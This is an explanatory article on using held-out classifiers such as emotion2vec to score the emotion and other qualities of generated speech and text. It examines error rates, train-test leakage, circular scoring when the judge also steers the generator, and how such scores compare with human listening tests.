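# Held-out classifiers as automatic judges of generated speech, text and images, and how far they agree with human listeners

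## How a classifier comes to judge generated output

People often ask generative models for speech, text or images with a particular quality, such as an angry voice, a cheerful review or a picture that looks like a watercolour. To measure how often a model delivers that quality, researchers can ask people to judge the outputs, or they can use an automatic judge, a second model that assigns each output a label or a score. Many automatic judges are classifiers, models that sort their inputs into a fixed set of categories. A held-out classifier is one used as a judge that had no part in training the generative model or in steering or selecting the outputs it labels.

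Much of the evidence on the method comes from text-to-speech (TTS), especially emotional speech. According to *EmoVoice* (2025), developers of earlier emotional TTS models often reported classification accuracy as their measure of success.

### The evaluation loop

Suppose a research team uses a TTS system to read 200 sentences in an angry voice and wants to know how many of the clips sound angry. The requested property, anger, is the target attribute, and the TTS system is the generator. The generator receives each sentence with an instruction, such as the word "angry" or a recording to imitate, and returns an audio clip. The team gives the classifier the clip without the instruction, so that the label depends on the audio alone. The classifier returns one label from its list, such as "angry" or "neutral", and the clip counts as a match if that label is the target. The score is the percentage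 of clips that match. If 116 of the 200 clips match, the system scores 58%, with a 95% margin of sampling error of about seven points either way.

Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *EME-TTS*, tested four TTS models this way. Each model produced 1,550 clips in five emotions (angry, happy, sad, surprised and neutral). They labelled every clip with a version of emotion2vec, a widely used open model for recognising emotion in speech. Their own model scored 0.73, and a competing model, CosyVoice2, scored 0.68.

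Some teams replace the match-or-mismatch count with the probability that the classifier assigns to the target emotion, which *CoCoEmo* (2026) calls target emotion probability. This probability distinguishes a clip scored 0.51 for anger from one scored 0.98, although both would usually count as matches.

Requesting only one emotion is a weak test, because a system that shouted every sentence would score perfectly on 200 requests for angry speech. This is one reason to request several emotions and report a score for each.

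### What a classifier is and how to read its errors

To train an emotion classifier, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights until its outputs match the labels on a set of recordings as closely as possible. The trained model converts a recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and then converts the embedding into one probability per emotion. The emotion with the highest probability becomes the label. The classifier can assign only labels from a fixed list, so even a sarcastic or weary clip gets one of them. *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* (Ge, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used eight labels: angry, disgusted, fearful, happy, neutral, sad, surprised and other.

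Developers test a classifier on labelled recordings that they kept out of training, because a model can memorise its training examples. They usually keep the test speakers out of training too. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for software that disguises a speaker's voice while preserving the words and the emotion. The organisers built the emotion classifier from unprocessed recordings of ten actors in five two-person conversations. They trained it on four conversations, tested it on the two unfamiliar speakers in the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every conversation.

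Accuracy is the share of test recordings that the classifier labels correctly. It means little without the chance level, the accuracy that guessing would achieve: 50% for two equally common classes, 20% for five and 12.5% for eight. *MEDUSA* (2025) describes the winning entry in a competition on emotion in natural, unstaged speech, which reached an accuracy of 43%. With eight emotions to choose from, that is more than three times the chance level, and still wrong more often than right. (The labels in such data come from listeners who often disagree among themselves, which limits what any model can reach.)

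A confusion matrix shows which emotions the classifier mislabels and which labels it gives them instead. Each row holds the recordings of one true emotion, and each column holds one label the classifier can assign. The figures below are invented and assume a test set of 200 recordings.

| True emotion | Labelled neutral | Labelled angry | Labelled sad | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (140) | 133 | 2 | 5 | 95% |
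| Angry (40) | 14 | 24 | 2 | 60% |
| Sad (20) | 11 | 1 | 8 | 40% |

The correct labels lie on the diagonal: 133 + 24 + 8 = 165, an accuracy of 82.5%. Recall is the share of a row that lies on the diagonal. It is 60% for the angry recordings, and the classifier labels most of the angry recordings it misses as neutral. The overall accuracy hides this because most of the recordings are neutral, so a model that labelled everything neutral would reach 70%.

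Average recall per class, also known as unweighted average recall or balanced accuracy, removes the effect of uneven classes. It is the sum of the recalls divided by the number of classes:

UAR = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

For the invented matrix it equals (95 + 60 + 40) / 3 = 65%, and the model that always answers "neutral" falls to 33%, the chance level for three classes. Tomashenko and colleagues chose this measure so that common emotions would not dominate the result, and *MERaLiON-SER* (2025) gives the same reason, noting that neutral and happy speech fill most spontaneous datasets while fear and disgust are rare. Macro-F1, another average over classes, also penalises a model for assigning a label too freely. One model in *Lessons Learnt* (2025) had an accuracy of 0.605 on eight emotions but a macro-F1 of only 0.355.

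When a classifier judges generated speech, each row of the confusion matrix now holds the clips for which the researchers *requested* a given emotion. If an angry request ends up in the neutral column, the generator may have produced flat speech or the classifier may have mislabelled angry speech, and the matrix doesn't show which. Published scores are usually the diagonal of this matrix. In *EmoShift* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), for example, the "accuracy" for each emotion is the share of requests for that emotion to which emotion2vec gave the matching label, which was 88% for angry and 65% for sad. The overall figure of 74% is the unweighted average of the five emotions, so accuracy and average recall are the same.

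### Why researchers replace listeners

A modest listening test is not very expensive. For *LILAC* (2026), which presents a speech compression method, researchers paid 40 online listeners a total of $136.62 to evaluate nine clips, each in eight versions. A larger test in *TTS-Guard* (2026) covered 450 clips with at least eight listeners per clip, or 3,600 ratings. The researchers recruited 24 people, dropped four who failed hidden checks on attention and consistency, and paid the remaining 20 listeners $25 an hour.

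On those terms, the loop in *EME-TTS* would cost roughly $5,200 in wages, before recruitment and screening. Four systems with 1,550 clips each make 6,200 clips, and eight ratings per clip make 49,600 ratings. At fifteen seconds per rating, that is about 207 hours of listening. A team that adjusts its model every few days would have to pay this again for every version. *Toward Human-Aligned Judgement of Speech Emotion Similarity* (2026) identifies this repetition during development as the difficulty. A classifier can label all 6,200 clips in one unattended run.

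Classifiers are also attractive because their judgments are repeatable. A fixed classifier with fixed settings gives the same clip the same label every time, whereas a new panel of listeners will give somewhat different answers. Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*, call human evaluation the gold standard but say its cost and poor reproducibility are why researchers look for substitutes. But as Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a score from a neural network depends on that network as well as on the speech. Two teams that use different classifiers, or different releases of one classifier, can get different scores for identical audio.

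### Four kinds of automatic judge

A classifier assigns a category, or a probability for each category. An embedding-similarity judge measures how close the embedding of a generated clip is to that of a reference recording. A rating predictor, trained on listeners' past scores, estimates the mean opinion score (MOS), the average rating a panel would give, usually on a scale of 1 to 5. An audio-language model is a language model that accepts sound, and researchers prompt it to rate or label a clip.

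All four appeared together in a 2026 competition for software that predicts listeners' ratings. In *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set baselines, simple entries for the contestants to beat. They used emotion2vec to estimate the probability of each emotion, a rating predictor called UTMOS to estimate naturalness, and the cosine similarity of two embeddings to measure how alike two speakers or accents sound. To judge how well a clip matched its intended emotion, they gave Google's Gemini the same instructions as the human listeners.

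The choice among the four depends largely on what a team has available. A similarity judge needs a reference recording. *AffectSpeech* (Qi, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), for example, compared each synthetic clip with a human recording. A classifier needs no reference but can judge only the categories it learned. An audio-language model can take on a new question once someone writes a prompt for it. *RVCBench* (2026) prompts the model to infer the intended emotion from the text, score from 0 to 3 how well the audio matches it, and ignore accent, speaker identity and sound quality.

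Evaluation methods for text divide in much the same way. Lan and colleagues sort them into five families, three of which (embedding-based, learning-based and LLM-based) correspond to similarity judges, rating predictors and language models respectively. The other two are rule-based measures, such as counts of overlapping words, and benchmarks that test specific abilities.

### What a reader of the score has to assume

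A score of 58% can be taken to mean that 58% of the clips sound angry only if the classifier's mistakes are rare or cancel out. Comparing two TTS systems instead requires the classifier to make mistakes equally often on both.

A little algebra shows why. Let *p* be the share of clips that really sound angry, *r* the share of those clips that the judge labels angry, and *f* the share of the remaining clips that the judge wrongly labels angry. The expected score *q* is then:

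*q* = *p* · *r* + (1 − *p*) · *f*

Suppose a judge has *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, and two systems each produce 200 clips. System A produces 120 angry clips, so its expected score is (108 + 8) / 200 = 58%. System B produces 150, so its expected score is (135 + 5) / 200 = 70%. The expected gap is 12 points, compared with a true gap of 15, and B is still ahead. When *r* and *f* are the same for both systems, the expected gap is *r* − *f* times the true gap, so the ranking is preserved as long as *r* is larger than *f*.

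Suppose B's voices are unlike the recordings in the classifier's training data, and the classifier labels only 60% of B's angry clips correctly. B's expected score falls to (90 + 5) / 200 = 47.5%. The better system now ranks below the worse one, and a reader can't tell from the two scores alone that the ranking is wrong.

A classifier's error rate can differ between the systems it judges. Ge and colleagues had people confirm that the emotion in their synthetic clips was clear, but on one set of sentences the classifier emotion2vec identified the intended emotion in only 33% of clips from one OpenAI model and 53% from another. They add that teams have used such classifiers to score and train TTS systems without testing the assumption that what a classifier learns from human speech carries over to synthetic speech.

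Li and colleagues also asked 11 listeners to name the emotion in 80 of the clips, so their study shows how the assumption works in practice. The table gives the share of clips in which the classifier and the listeners each identified the requested emotion. EmoSpeech is an earlier model, and the reduced EME-TTS lacks a component that strengthens the emphasis on chosen words.

| System | All: classifier | All: listeners | Angry: classifier | Angry: listeners | Surprised: classifier | Surprised: listeners |
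|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice2 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| EmoSpeech | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| EME-TTS, reduced | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| EME-TTS | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

The classifier labelled half of CosyVoice2's angry clips "angry" (0.51), but listeners rarely heard anger in them (0.07). For surprise, listeners recognised far more than the classifier did. The ranking changes too. Adding the emphasis component barely changed the classifier's score (0.74 without it, 0.73 with it) but raised the listeners' score from 0.58 to 0.67. The listeners' scores rest on few answers, because they heard only a small selection of the clips the classifier labelled. If the 80 clips were spread evenly over four systems and five emotions, each score comes from four clips and 44 answers, and the 0.07 represents three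 answers. A gap as wide as 0.51 against 0.07 is hard to attribute to sampling alone, but a difference of a few points in this table could be.

### Carrying an attribute and being heard to carry it

An evaluation of this kind can test whether the output has the target attribute and whether listeners would say it does. For some attributes, the first can be tested without listeners. Software can measure whether pitch rises at the end of a sentence, as in a question, even when nobody notices the rise. Anger has no such measurement, but a classifier trained on acted recordings can show that a clip resembles what actors produced when asked to sound angry. That resemblance is related to how the clip sounds to people but is not the same thing.

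Generated speech can contain a requested feature without conveying the intended emotion to listeners. In *Toward Natural Emotional Text-To-Speech System with Fine-Grained Non-Verbal Expression Control* (2026), researchers added laughter to synthetic speech to make it sound happy. In one version the laughs were quiet and subdued, and many listeners thought the speaker was sad, though a laughter detector would have been right to report laughter. In *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (2026), three people labelled the emotion in 150 synthetic clips, and their majority vote matched the intended emotion in 64.6% of them. A classifier that matched the intended emotion on every clip would have disagreed with the majority vote on about a third of them.

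In *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) advise reviewers that a paper on speech synthesis should include a listening test or justify its absence, since listeners are typically the end users. They also ask authors to write "predicted MOS" (mean opinion score) for a rating that comes from software, because no listener gave that rating.

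## Building the judge and keeping it separate from the generator

Labelled emotional speech is scarce. SAVEE, a common test collection, has half an hour of audio from four speakers. So researchers seldom train an emotion classifier from scratch. Instead, they take a speech encoder, a large network that has learned general patterns of speech from unlabelled recordings, and train a small classification layer on its output using labelled recordings.

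### How emotion2vec became a classifier

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *emotion2vec*, started from an encoder trained on 960 hours of read English. They trained it further, without emotion labels, on 262 hours of emotional English speech from five collections, including podcasts, YouTube videos, acted dialogues and the television series *Friends*.

Training uses two copies of the network, a teacher and a student. The teacher processes a whole recording, while the student processes the same recording with stretches blanked out and learns to reproduce the teacher's output for those stretches. The student also learns to match the teacher's average output over the whole clip. This second objective is meant to capture the overall emotional tone, but it added only about one point of accuracy. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. The finished encoder turns each second of audio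 into 50 embeddings of 768 numbers each.

Ma and colleagues built a classifier by freezing the encoder, which has about 94 million weights, and training two layers with about 0.2 million weights on top of it. Their labelled recordings came from IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations between ten speakers. The classifier reached 71.8% accuracy when sorting speech into four emotions, tested on conversations it had not been trained on.

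Teams that want a ready-made judge can download a later series, *emotion2vec+*. Its developers fine-tuned the smallest version on 201 hours of academic emotion recordings, the middle one on 4,788 hours and the largest on 42,526. They trained the two larger versions with pseudo-labels, assigned by a model instead of people, so a smaller model's mistakes about anger can pass into a larger one. The model card doesn't list the recordings, so a user of the largest version can't check whether it was trained on a particular corpus.

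The judge's labels have to cover what the generator is asked to produce. Ma and colleagues merged "excited" with "happy" to balance their classes, which left angry, happy, neutral and sad. A judge with those four labels can never classify a clip as surprised, and it can't distinguish an excited clip from a contented one. The emotion2vec+ models have nine labels, including "other" and "unknown", and a team has to decide how to handle those two. Suppose a clip meant to sound angry gets probabilities of 0.35 for angry, 0.40 for other and 0.25 for neutral. It counts as a miss because the top label is "other". If the team drops "other" and "unknown" and takes the most probable remaining label, the same clip counts as a match.

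### What a judge can be held out from

Researchers use "held out" for several kinds of separation, and a judge can have one without the others.

| Judge kept apart from | Typical leak | What the leak inflates |
|---|---|---|
| The generator's training data | Judge and generator learn from the same labelled corpus | The generator's score, because output that copies the corpus's style also looks right to the judge |
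| The signal that steers, rewards or selects outputs | The judge helps to choose the outputs it later scores | The generator's score, because the judge's mistakes count as successes |
| The speakers and sentences tested | The same voices appear in the judge's training and test recordings | The judge's own accuracy, and so the reader's trust in every score it gives |
| The encoder or corpus behind the steering model | A "second" judge rests on the same base as the first | The apparent independence of the second score |

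### Familiar voices in the test set

Speakers who appear in both the training and test data can account for a large part of a classifier's published accuracy. The audit in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) includes emotion classifiers that Ahmed and co-authors published in 2023. Ahmed's team enlarged the dataset with altered copies of the recordings, then split everything at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. Copies of the same clip, and clips of the same speaker, could therefore end up in both sets. The auditors repeated this procedure, then ran a stricter version in which no test speaker appeared in the training data.

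| Dataset | Speakers | Emotions | Published accuracy | Repeated with leaks | Strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMO-DB (German) | 10 | 7 | 91.9% | 92.2% | 54.4% |
| RAVDESS (English) | 24 | 8 | 94.0% | 83.3% | 38.7% |
| SAVEE (English) | 4 | 7 | 91.1% | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Random guessing among seven emotions would give about 14% accuracy. The strict version removes both the duplicated clips and the familiar voices, so the table doesn't separate their effects.

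The same question applies to emotion2vec. Ma and colleagues kept the test speakers separate for their 71.8% on IEMOCAP, but they split RAVDESS, SAVEE and EMO-DB at random, with results of 82% to 84%. Those higher figures describe accuracy on voices that were probably also in the classification layer's training data. They also ran a version of the IEMOCAP test that picked the best classifier using the test recordings themselves, as some earlier work does. Accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.5%, and from 72.9% to 77.6% when they tested one speaker at a time. Some of that rise may come from the extra training data this arrangement frees up.

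*EMO-SUPERB* (2024) reports that half of the previous studies on IEMOCAP, a dataset of conversations, split its recordings at random. It also notes that a clip of one speaker often contains the partner's voice, because people interrupt and talk over each other, so it keeps both partners in a conversation on the same side of the split.

*Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) examines a related task, detecting depression from speech. A person labelled as depressed has that label in every recording, so a model can get the label right by recognising the voice, without learning anything about depression. A system that could barely identify speakers was 62% to 67% accurate, and accuracy was much higher only where identity information survived. The problem is milder for emotion because one actor performs many emotions, but a classifier can still learn how a particular actor performs anger,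 which helps little with a new voice.

### When the judge also chooses the output

Selecting clips with the judge can inflate a generator's score even without any training. Suppose 30% of a generator's clips sound angry, and the judge labels 90% of the angry clips and 10% of the others "angry". The generator's score is then 34%. If the team instead produces five clips for each sentence and keeps one labelled "angry" whenever possible, the score rises to 87%, because at least one of the five gets that label in 1 − 0.66⁵ = 87% of cases.

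About 70% of the kept clips really sound angry. Much of the improvement is real, but the selection also keeps clips that the judge mislabelled as angry. A second judge with the same error rates that makes its mistakes on different clips would label 66% of the kept clips angry. If the second judge makes the same mistakes as the first, it will also label 87% of them angry, and its agreement adds no evidence.

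Researchers on controlled text generation met this problem early, and they distinguish an internal classifier, which guides the generator, from an external one, which doesn't. Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022) reported results from both in *Mix and Match*. Their system writes a sentence by repeatedly masking a word and proposing a replacement. It tends to accept replacements that improve a combined score, part of which comes from a sentiment classifier. They remark that high accuracy on the internal classifier is natural, since the system samples from it. For external judges, they reserved classifiers published by other people.

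The table gives the share of generated sentences with the requested sentiment, positive or negative, for the paper's system and for PPLM, an earlier method that steers generation with a different classifier.

| Length in tokens | Mix and Match, internal | Mix and Match, external | PPLM, internal | PPLM, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 94.3% | 65.1% | 71.7% | 58.0% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 65.9% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
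| 50 | 93.8% | 68.6% | 73.6% | 60.7% |

Mix and Match leads PPLM by 20 to 23 points on the internal classifier and by 7 to 8 on the external one. PPLM scores 13 to 17 points lower on the external classifier than on the internal one. Neither classifier steered PPLM, so this drop reflects the external classifier's stricter scoring of this kind of text. Mix and Match drops by 25 to 30 points. The difference between the two drops, roughly 12 to 16 points, is a fair estimate of how much steering by the internal classifier raised Mix and Match's score.

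Another check is to score human writing with the classifier that steers the generator. In a task where systems rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, this classifier accepted 83.7% of human rewrites and 97.5% of those from one version of Mix and Match. The system probably scored about 14 points higher than people because it had learned what the classifier accepts as well as how to change sentiment.

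In a further task, Mireshghallah and colleagues edited sentences to change how much initiative a character shows ("wishes" might become "pursues"). They measured success with a trained classifier and with a count based on a word list, and edits passed each measure more often when that measure had guided the editing. When the classifier was the guide, 96.5% of the edits passed the classifier and 69.0% passed the word list. When the word list was the guide, 23.1% passed the classifier and 86.0% passed the word list.

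An external classifier can have its own faults. For rewriting informal sentences as formal ones, the external judge accepted only 9.4% of the formal versions that people had written and 23.1% of one system's, so neither figure is a good measure of formality. The two sentiment judges were both versions of the language model BERT trained on Yelp reviews, so they may have shared some mistakes, and the external scores could still be too high.

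### When no external judge exists

A year earlier, Yu, Yu and Sagae (2021), in *Attribute Alignment*, trained a small add-on network to steer the language model GPT-2 toward a sentiment or a topic. They trained an external sentiment judge on a different dataset, film reviews from IMDB, where it reached 88.5% accuracy. No other dataset used the same topic categories, so they trained the topic judges on the same two collections as the generator, but on a separate portion of each.

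They compared their best system with a rival called GeDi, using both classifiers and people, who rated relevance from 1 to 5.

| Task | Judge's training data | GeDi: classifier | Yu and colleagues: classifier | GeDi: people | Yu and colleagues: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | A different dataset | 40.0% | 64.5% | 2.18 | 3.49 |
| News topics | The generator's own collection | 91.6% | 64.8% | 4.75 | 4.54 |

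On sentiment, the external classifier's scores and people's ratings both showed a wide gap in the same direction. On topics, GeDi scored 27 points higher with the classifier, but people saw almost no difference. GeDi repeats topic words, which may have raised its score from a classifier trained on the same news articles. The disagreement could also come from how sentences were selected. People rated only the most relevant sentence from each batch of ten, which helps a less consistent system more, while the classifier's figure is an average over all of them.

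Even the sentiment judge was close to the generator, since both had learned from film reviews. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned all of GPT-2 on those reviews, it got the highest sentiment score, 78.8%, and another classifier gave its sentences a 92.2% probability of coming from the review corpus. The sentiment score may partly reflect how much the sentences sound like film reviews.

### Emotion steering with emotion2vec on both sides

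In *EmoSteer-TTS*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the emotion of synthetic speech by activation steering, which means adding a vector to a network's internal activations while it generates. To make speech sadder, for example, they subtracted the average activations for neutral speech from those for sad speech. This gave a sequence of vectors, which they call tokens, only some of which affect the emotion. To find those, they synthesised a clip with each token applied separately and recorded the probability of sadness that emotion2vec assigned to the clip. They kept the 200 tokens with the highest probabilities and weighted them by those probabilities.

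Xie and colleagues had already used emotion2vec to filter the source recordings, discarding any clip whose label it didn't confirm with a confidence of at least 0.6. They also settled on 200 tokens because emotion2vec's probabilities stopped rising for most emotions around that number. They ran this comparison with the same neutral reference recordings as the main evaluation.

The final emotion score is the cosine similarity between the embedding of a generated clip and the embeddings of 100 human recordings of the target emotion. This score is circular because the embeddings come from emotion2vec, which was also used in the steering. To guard against this problem, which they call metric overfitting, Xie and colleagues also computed the similarity with SenseVoice, a speech model that was not.

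| System | emotion2vec similarity | SenseVoice similarity |
|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS, unsteered | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| F5-TTS, steered | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| E2-TTS, unsteered | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| E2-TTS, steered | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| CosyVoice2, steered | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| FleSpeech, a rival method | 0.29 | 0.26 |

The gain from steering is about as large with SenseVoice as the judge as with emotion2vec, so circular scoring doesn't explain it. The lead over other methods is much less certain, because FleSpeech ties with the best steered system and the scores for rival methods come from demonstration clips published by their developers. Several other experiments use only emotion2vec as the judge, including one that replaced fear with happiness and measured the change in each emotion's probability.

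The two models may also not be fully separate. Researchers at Alibaba helped to build both emotion2vec and SenseVoice, and Xie and colleagues used the largest emotion2vec+ model, whose training recordings are undisclosed, so outsiders cannot rule out overlap in the training data.

Listeners rated how natural the speech was, how smoothly an emotion grew stronger, and how completely an emotion had been removed. None of these ratings required them to name the emotion in a converted clip. The only evidence on whether a clip steered toward sadness sounds sad rather than, for example, tired comes from models.

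### Steering a melody that software can measure

English speakers usually end statements with a falling pitch and many questions with a rising one. In *Steering Intonational Tunes in Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Vigneaux and Cole (2026) tried to turn one pattern into the other in two TTS systems, CSM and Fish Audio S2. Because the target was a pitch movement, they could check a trained judge against a direct measurement.

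Each system read three short sentences, such as "He modeled Harmony", in ten voices. Each voice read each sentence three times with a full stop and three times with a question mark, for 180 clips per system. Vigneaux and Cole then steered the statements toward a rise and the questions toward a fall, using vectors they derived from recordings of people imitating rising and falling melodies.

The main measure is the average pitch over the last fifth of the final word minus the average over the first fifth. Pitch is on the ERB scale, on which equal steps sound about equally large, and a clip counts as rising if the difference exceeds +0.38. Zero would have been a poor boundary because the systems' statements are flat rather than falling.

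Alongside this, they used a probe, a small classifier that takes another network's embeddings as input. The probe uses embeddings from HuBERT, a general speech encoder, and was trained on the human imitations to tell whether a melody ends high or low. It averaged 97.2% accuracy on held-out human recordings over five random splits.

Before the probe was used on steered speech, it was tested on the 180 unmodified clips from each system. It matched the punctuation mark in 87% of CSM's clips and 92% of S2's, and the pitch measure matched it in 88% and 93%. The drop from 97% is probably not all due to probe errors, since the systems don't always follow the punctuation. By the pitch measure, 17% of CSM's statements rose and 7% of its questions did not.

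This baseline showed that a second probe, for the pitch accent at the start of the melody, was at chance on generated speech, although it had reached 92.3% on human speech, so Vigneaux and Cole dropped it as a judge. They add that the probe may not be at fault, because the generated statements and questions hardly differ in their accents, which left it little to detect.

After steering, the pitch measure put 56% to 72% of the clips on the other side of the boundary, depending on the system and the direction. The probe's figures were within 12 percentage points of the pitch measure's at every steering strength. Generating a CSM statement again without steering moved it across the boundary 20% of the time. The agreement between the two matters because the pitch measure was not fully held out, since Vigneaux and Cole used it and three other acoustic measures to choose the steering strength.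 The probe had no part in that choice, but it was not fully separate either. It was trained on the same collection of human imitations as the steering vectors, and the ten generated voices were copies of speakers in that collection.

A third probe, which sorts melodies into five classes, shows what can go wrong when a judge must assign a class to every word. Strong steering toward a fall sometimes made the voice creak or lose its pitch. The pitch method leaves such words unlabelled. The probe labelled 85% of them in CSM and 89% in S2 as the low, flat melody typical of the systems' statements, so it would have counted broken voices as successful falls.

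Vigneaux and Cole ran no listening test. They estimated naturalness with UTMOS, which predicts ratings, and they say that such measures are a substitute for listeners. Their results show that the pitch moved, but not whether people would hear a question.

### What a paper should state about its judge

- The exact model and release, its full list of labels, and what the team did with labels such as "other" that nobody requested.
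- The recordings behind the encoder and behind the classification layer, any overlap with the generator's training or steering data, and whether part of this is undisclosed.
- The judge's accuracy on human recordings for each class, next to the chance level, and whether the test speakers, their conversation partners, the sentences and any altered copies were absent from training.
- Every point at which the judge, or a model built on the same base, influenced the output, including data filtering, steering, rewards, the choice of settings and the choice of clips.
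- The judge's score on the unmodified generator and, where they exist, on human recordings of the same targets.
- A second judge or a direct measurement, and what it has in common with the first.
- The treatment of clips that are too damaged to label.
- Whether people listened, which clips they heard, how the team picked those clips, and the exact question the listeners answered.

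## What listeners can and cannot tell us

Researchers check an automatic judge of synthetic speech by asking people about the same clips. The answers depend on the question, on what else the listeners hear or see, and on who is listening. Listeners disagree about emotion, which limits how closely any judge can match them, and researchers can calculate that limit.

### Four kinds of listening test

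In a forced-choice test by Eskimez, Imade and colleagues (*Emotion Classification*, 2016), 138 online workers listened to recordings of actors reading dates and times in six emotions and picked one emotion from a list. Of their 7,270 answers, 60.4% matched the emotion the actor was performing, compared with about 17% for guessing. The workers recognised 78% of neutral clips but only 33% of disgusted ones, and they labelled 28% of the disgusted clips neutral. They were hardly more accurate when they felt confident (60.6%) than when they felt unsure (59.6%).

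A classifier trained on other actors from the same collection identified the performed emotion 72.9% of the time. It was better than the workers at identifying the emotion the actors intended, but not necessarily at predicting what people hear.

A fixed list of options also forces listeners to choose one even when none fits. In *The MSP-Podcast Corpus*, Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025) therefore let raters choose "other" and type their own word. The corpus contains 409 hours of English podcast speech, with at least five raters per clip. The most common typed words included "confused", "excited" and "concerned".

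In a rating test, listeners are told the target emotion and rate how well the clip conveys it. The ratings show degrees of success, but naming the emotion may help listeners hear it. In a test with open answers, listeners could call a clip "tired" even if it scores well for sadness. In *EmoTra-TTS* (2026), ten listeners rated speech that changes emotion partway through a sentence, with separate scores for emotion, sound quality and smoothness of the change. Each system got about 250 ratings for 200 clips. These ratings can be used to compare system averages, but with only about one per clip, they give little evidence of which clips succeeded.

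A comparison test presents two clips, A and B, and often a reference, X. Listeners choose the clip that is closer to the reference, which works well for qualities that are hard to name, such as an accent. The result is relative, so the winner may still be a poor match. An even split can mean either that nobody hears a difference or that half the listeners firmly prefer each clip. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) separates the two cases by adding a "no preference" button and reporting the share of answers that favour either clip. If 10 of 100 listeners choose A, 10 choose B and 80 have no preference, that share is 20%. If 50 choose each clip, it is 100%.

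Listeners can also rate a clip on continuous scales of valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how activated it is). Busso and colleagues' raters used scales from 1 to 7, and the Finnish raters in *Investigating Affect Mining Techniques for Annotation Sample Selection* (2025) moved sliders between −1 and 1. Such scales can record mild shifts that a category label misses, but people use the scales differently, and some rarely choose scores far from the middle. Normalising the Finnish raters' scores significantly improved their agreement.

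### How the design changes the result

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Evaluation of Accent Similarity in Speech Synthesis*, tested the listening test itself with a comparison whose answer they thought they knew. The reference was a woman with an Edinburgh accent. Candidate A was a recording of a man with a similar accent, passed through software that rebuilds the audio with slight artefacts. Candidate B was an imitation of the same man by XTTS, a TTS model that makes noticeable accent errors. Listeners, all born and living in Scotland, chose the clip with the closer accent. They were told to ignore differences in voice, gender and audio quality, so they should have preferred A.

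In the plain version of the test, preference for A was near or below 50%, and screening the listeners made no real difference. Zhong and colleagues then ran a version that showed listeners a transcript, and another that also asked them to highlight the parts of the text where they heard accent differences. They ran all three versions with and without screening, and the table covers the three screened designs. A result counts as significant if listeners with no real preference would show one at least that strong less than 5% of the time.

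| Screened design | Average time | Listeners rejected | Valid listeners needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 16.9 minutes | 16.7% | Not reached with 15 |
| With transcript | 18.5 minutes | 11.8% | No more than 10 |
| With transcript and highlighting | 30.6 minutes | 25.0% | 5 |

The best design gave a 64.1% preference for A, with a margin of 6.7 points. It needed half as many listeners as the transcript alone, but each listener took much longer. Both designs cost about £40, counting rejected listeners, at the £12 an hour that Zhong and colleagues paid. Highlighting is therefore most useful when few people with the right accent are available.

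Every rejected listener had passed the attention checks but couldn't identify the reference accent, giving answers such as "Southern England". Attention checks alone would have kept listeners who couldn't hear what the test was about.

The figure of five comes from random subsets of 15 listeners, and the study used one pair of systems and one accent. Still, it shows how a weak test can mislead a team checking an automatic judge. A judge that correctly placed A ahead of B would have appeared to disagree with the listeners in the plain test. When listeners find no difference, Cooper and colleagues advise checking whether the test had enough of them. That check alone would not have solved the problem here, because the plain test probably needed a better design rather than more listeners.

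Around September 2021, Busso and colleagues noticed signs of bots on their crowdsourcing platform, including workers who labelled every clip in a batch "happy". They removed 430 workers and 44,968 annotations. Trained students then rated the affected clips again, and agreement rose significantly. The students received weekly reports on how well they agreed with their colleagues, and those whose agreement fell below a threshold had to practise on clips where they had differed from the others. This probably removed careless answers, but it may also have taught students to answer like one another, which would explain part of the rise in agreement.

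### How far listeners agree about emotion

Researchers often measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa for categories and Krippendorff's alpha for ratings. On both, 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Burkhardt, Reichel and colleagues (2023), in *Going Retro*, changed the pitch and speed of Google's synthetic voices to convey three levels of arousal and three of valence. The sentences were deliberately neutral, such as the German for "it will happen in seven hours". Ten raters labelled 72 clips, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.46 for arousal but only 0.11 for valence. Low agreement can mean that the listeners judged poorly or that the clips conveyed little. The better of the two methods conveyed the intended arousal 76% of the time but the intended valence only 43% of the time, against 33% for guessing, so the clips explain at least part of the low agreement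 on valence.

In the podcast corpus, the order is reversed, with higher agreement on valence (0.508) than on arousal (0.441). Podcast listeners also hear what the speaker is talking about, and Burkhardt and colleagues note that words carry much of the information about valence. In a listening test, neutral sentences remove that cue, while emotional sentences may lead listeners to judge the text as much as the voice.

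Agreement also depends on which clips the raters hear. Busso and colleagues built several test sets with the same annotation method.

| Set | Selection of clips | Emotion category (kappa) | Valence (alpha) | Arousal (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | Mostly chosen by models to find emotional speech | 0.411 | 0.508 | 0.441 |
| Test 2 | All usable clips from 117 podcasts | 0.294 | 0.228 | 0.205 |
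| Test 3 | 400 clips for each of eight emotions | 0.510 | 0.593 | 0.610 |

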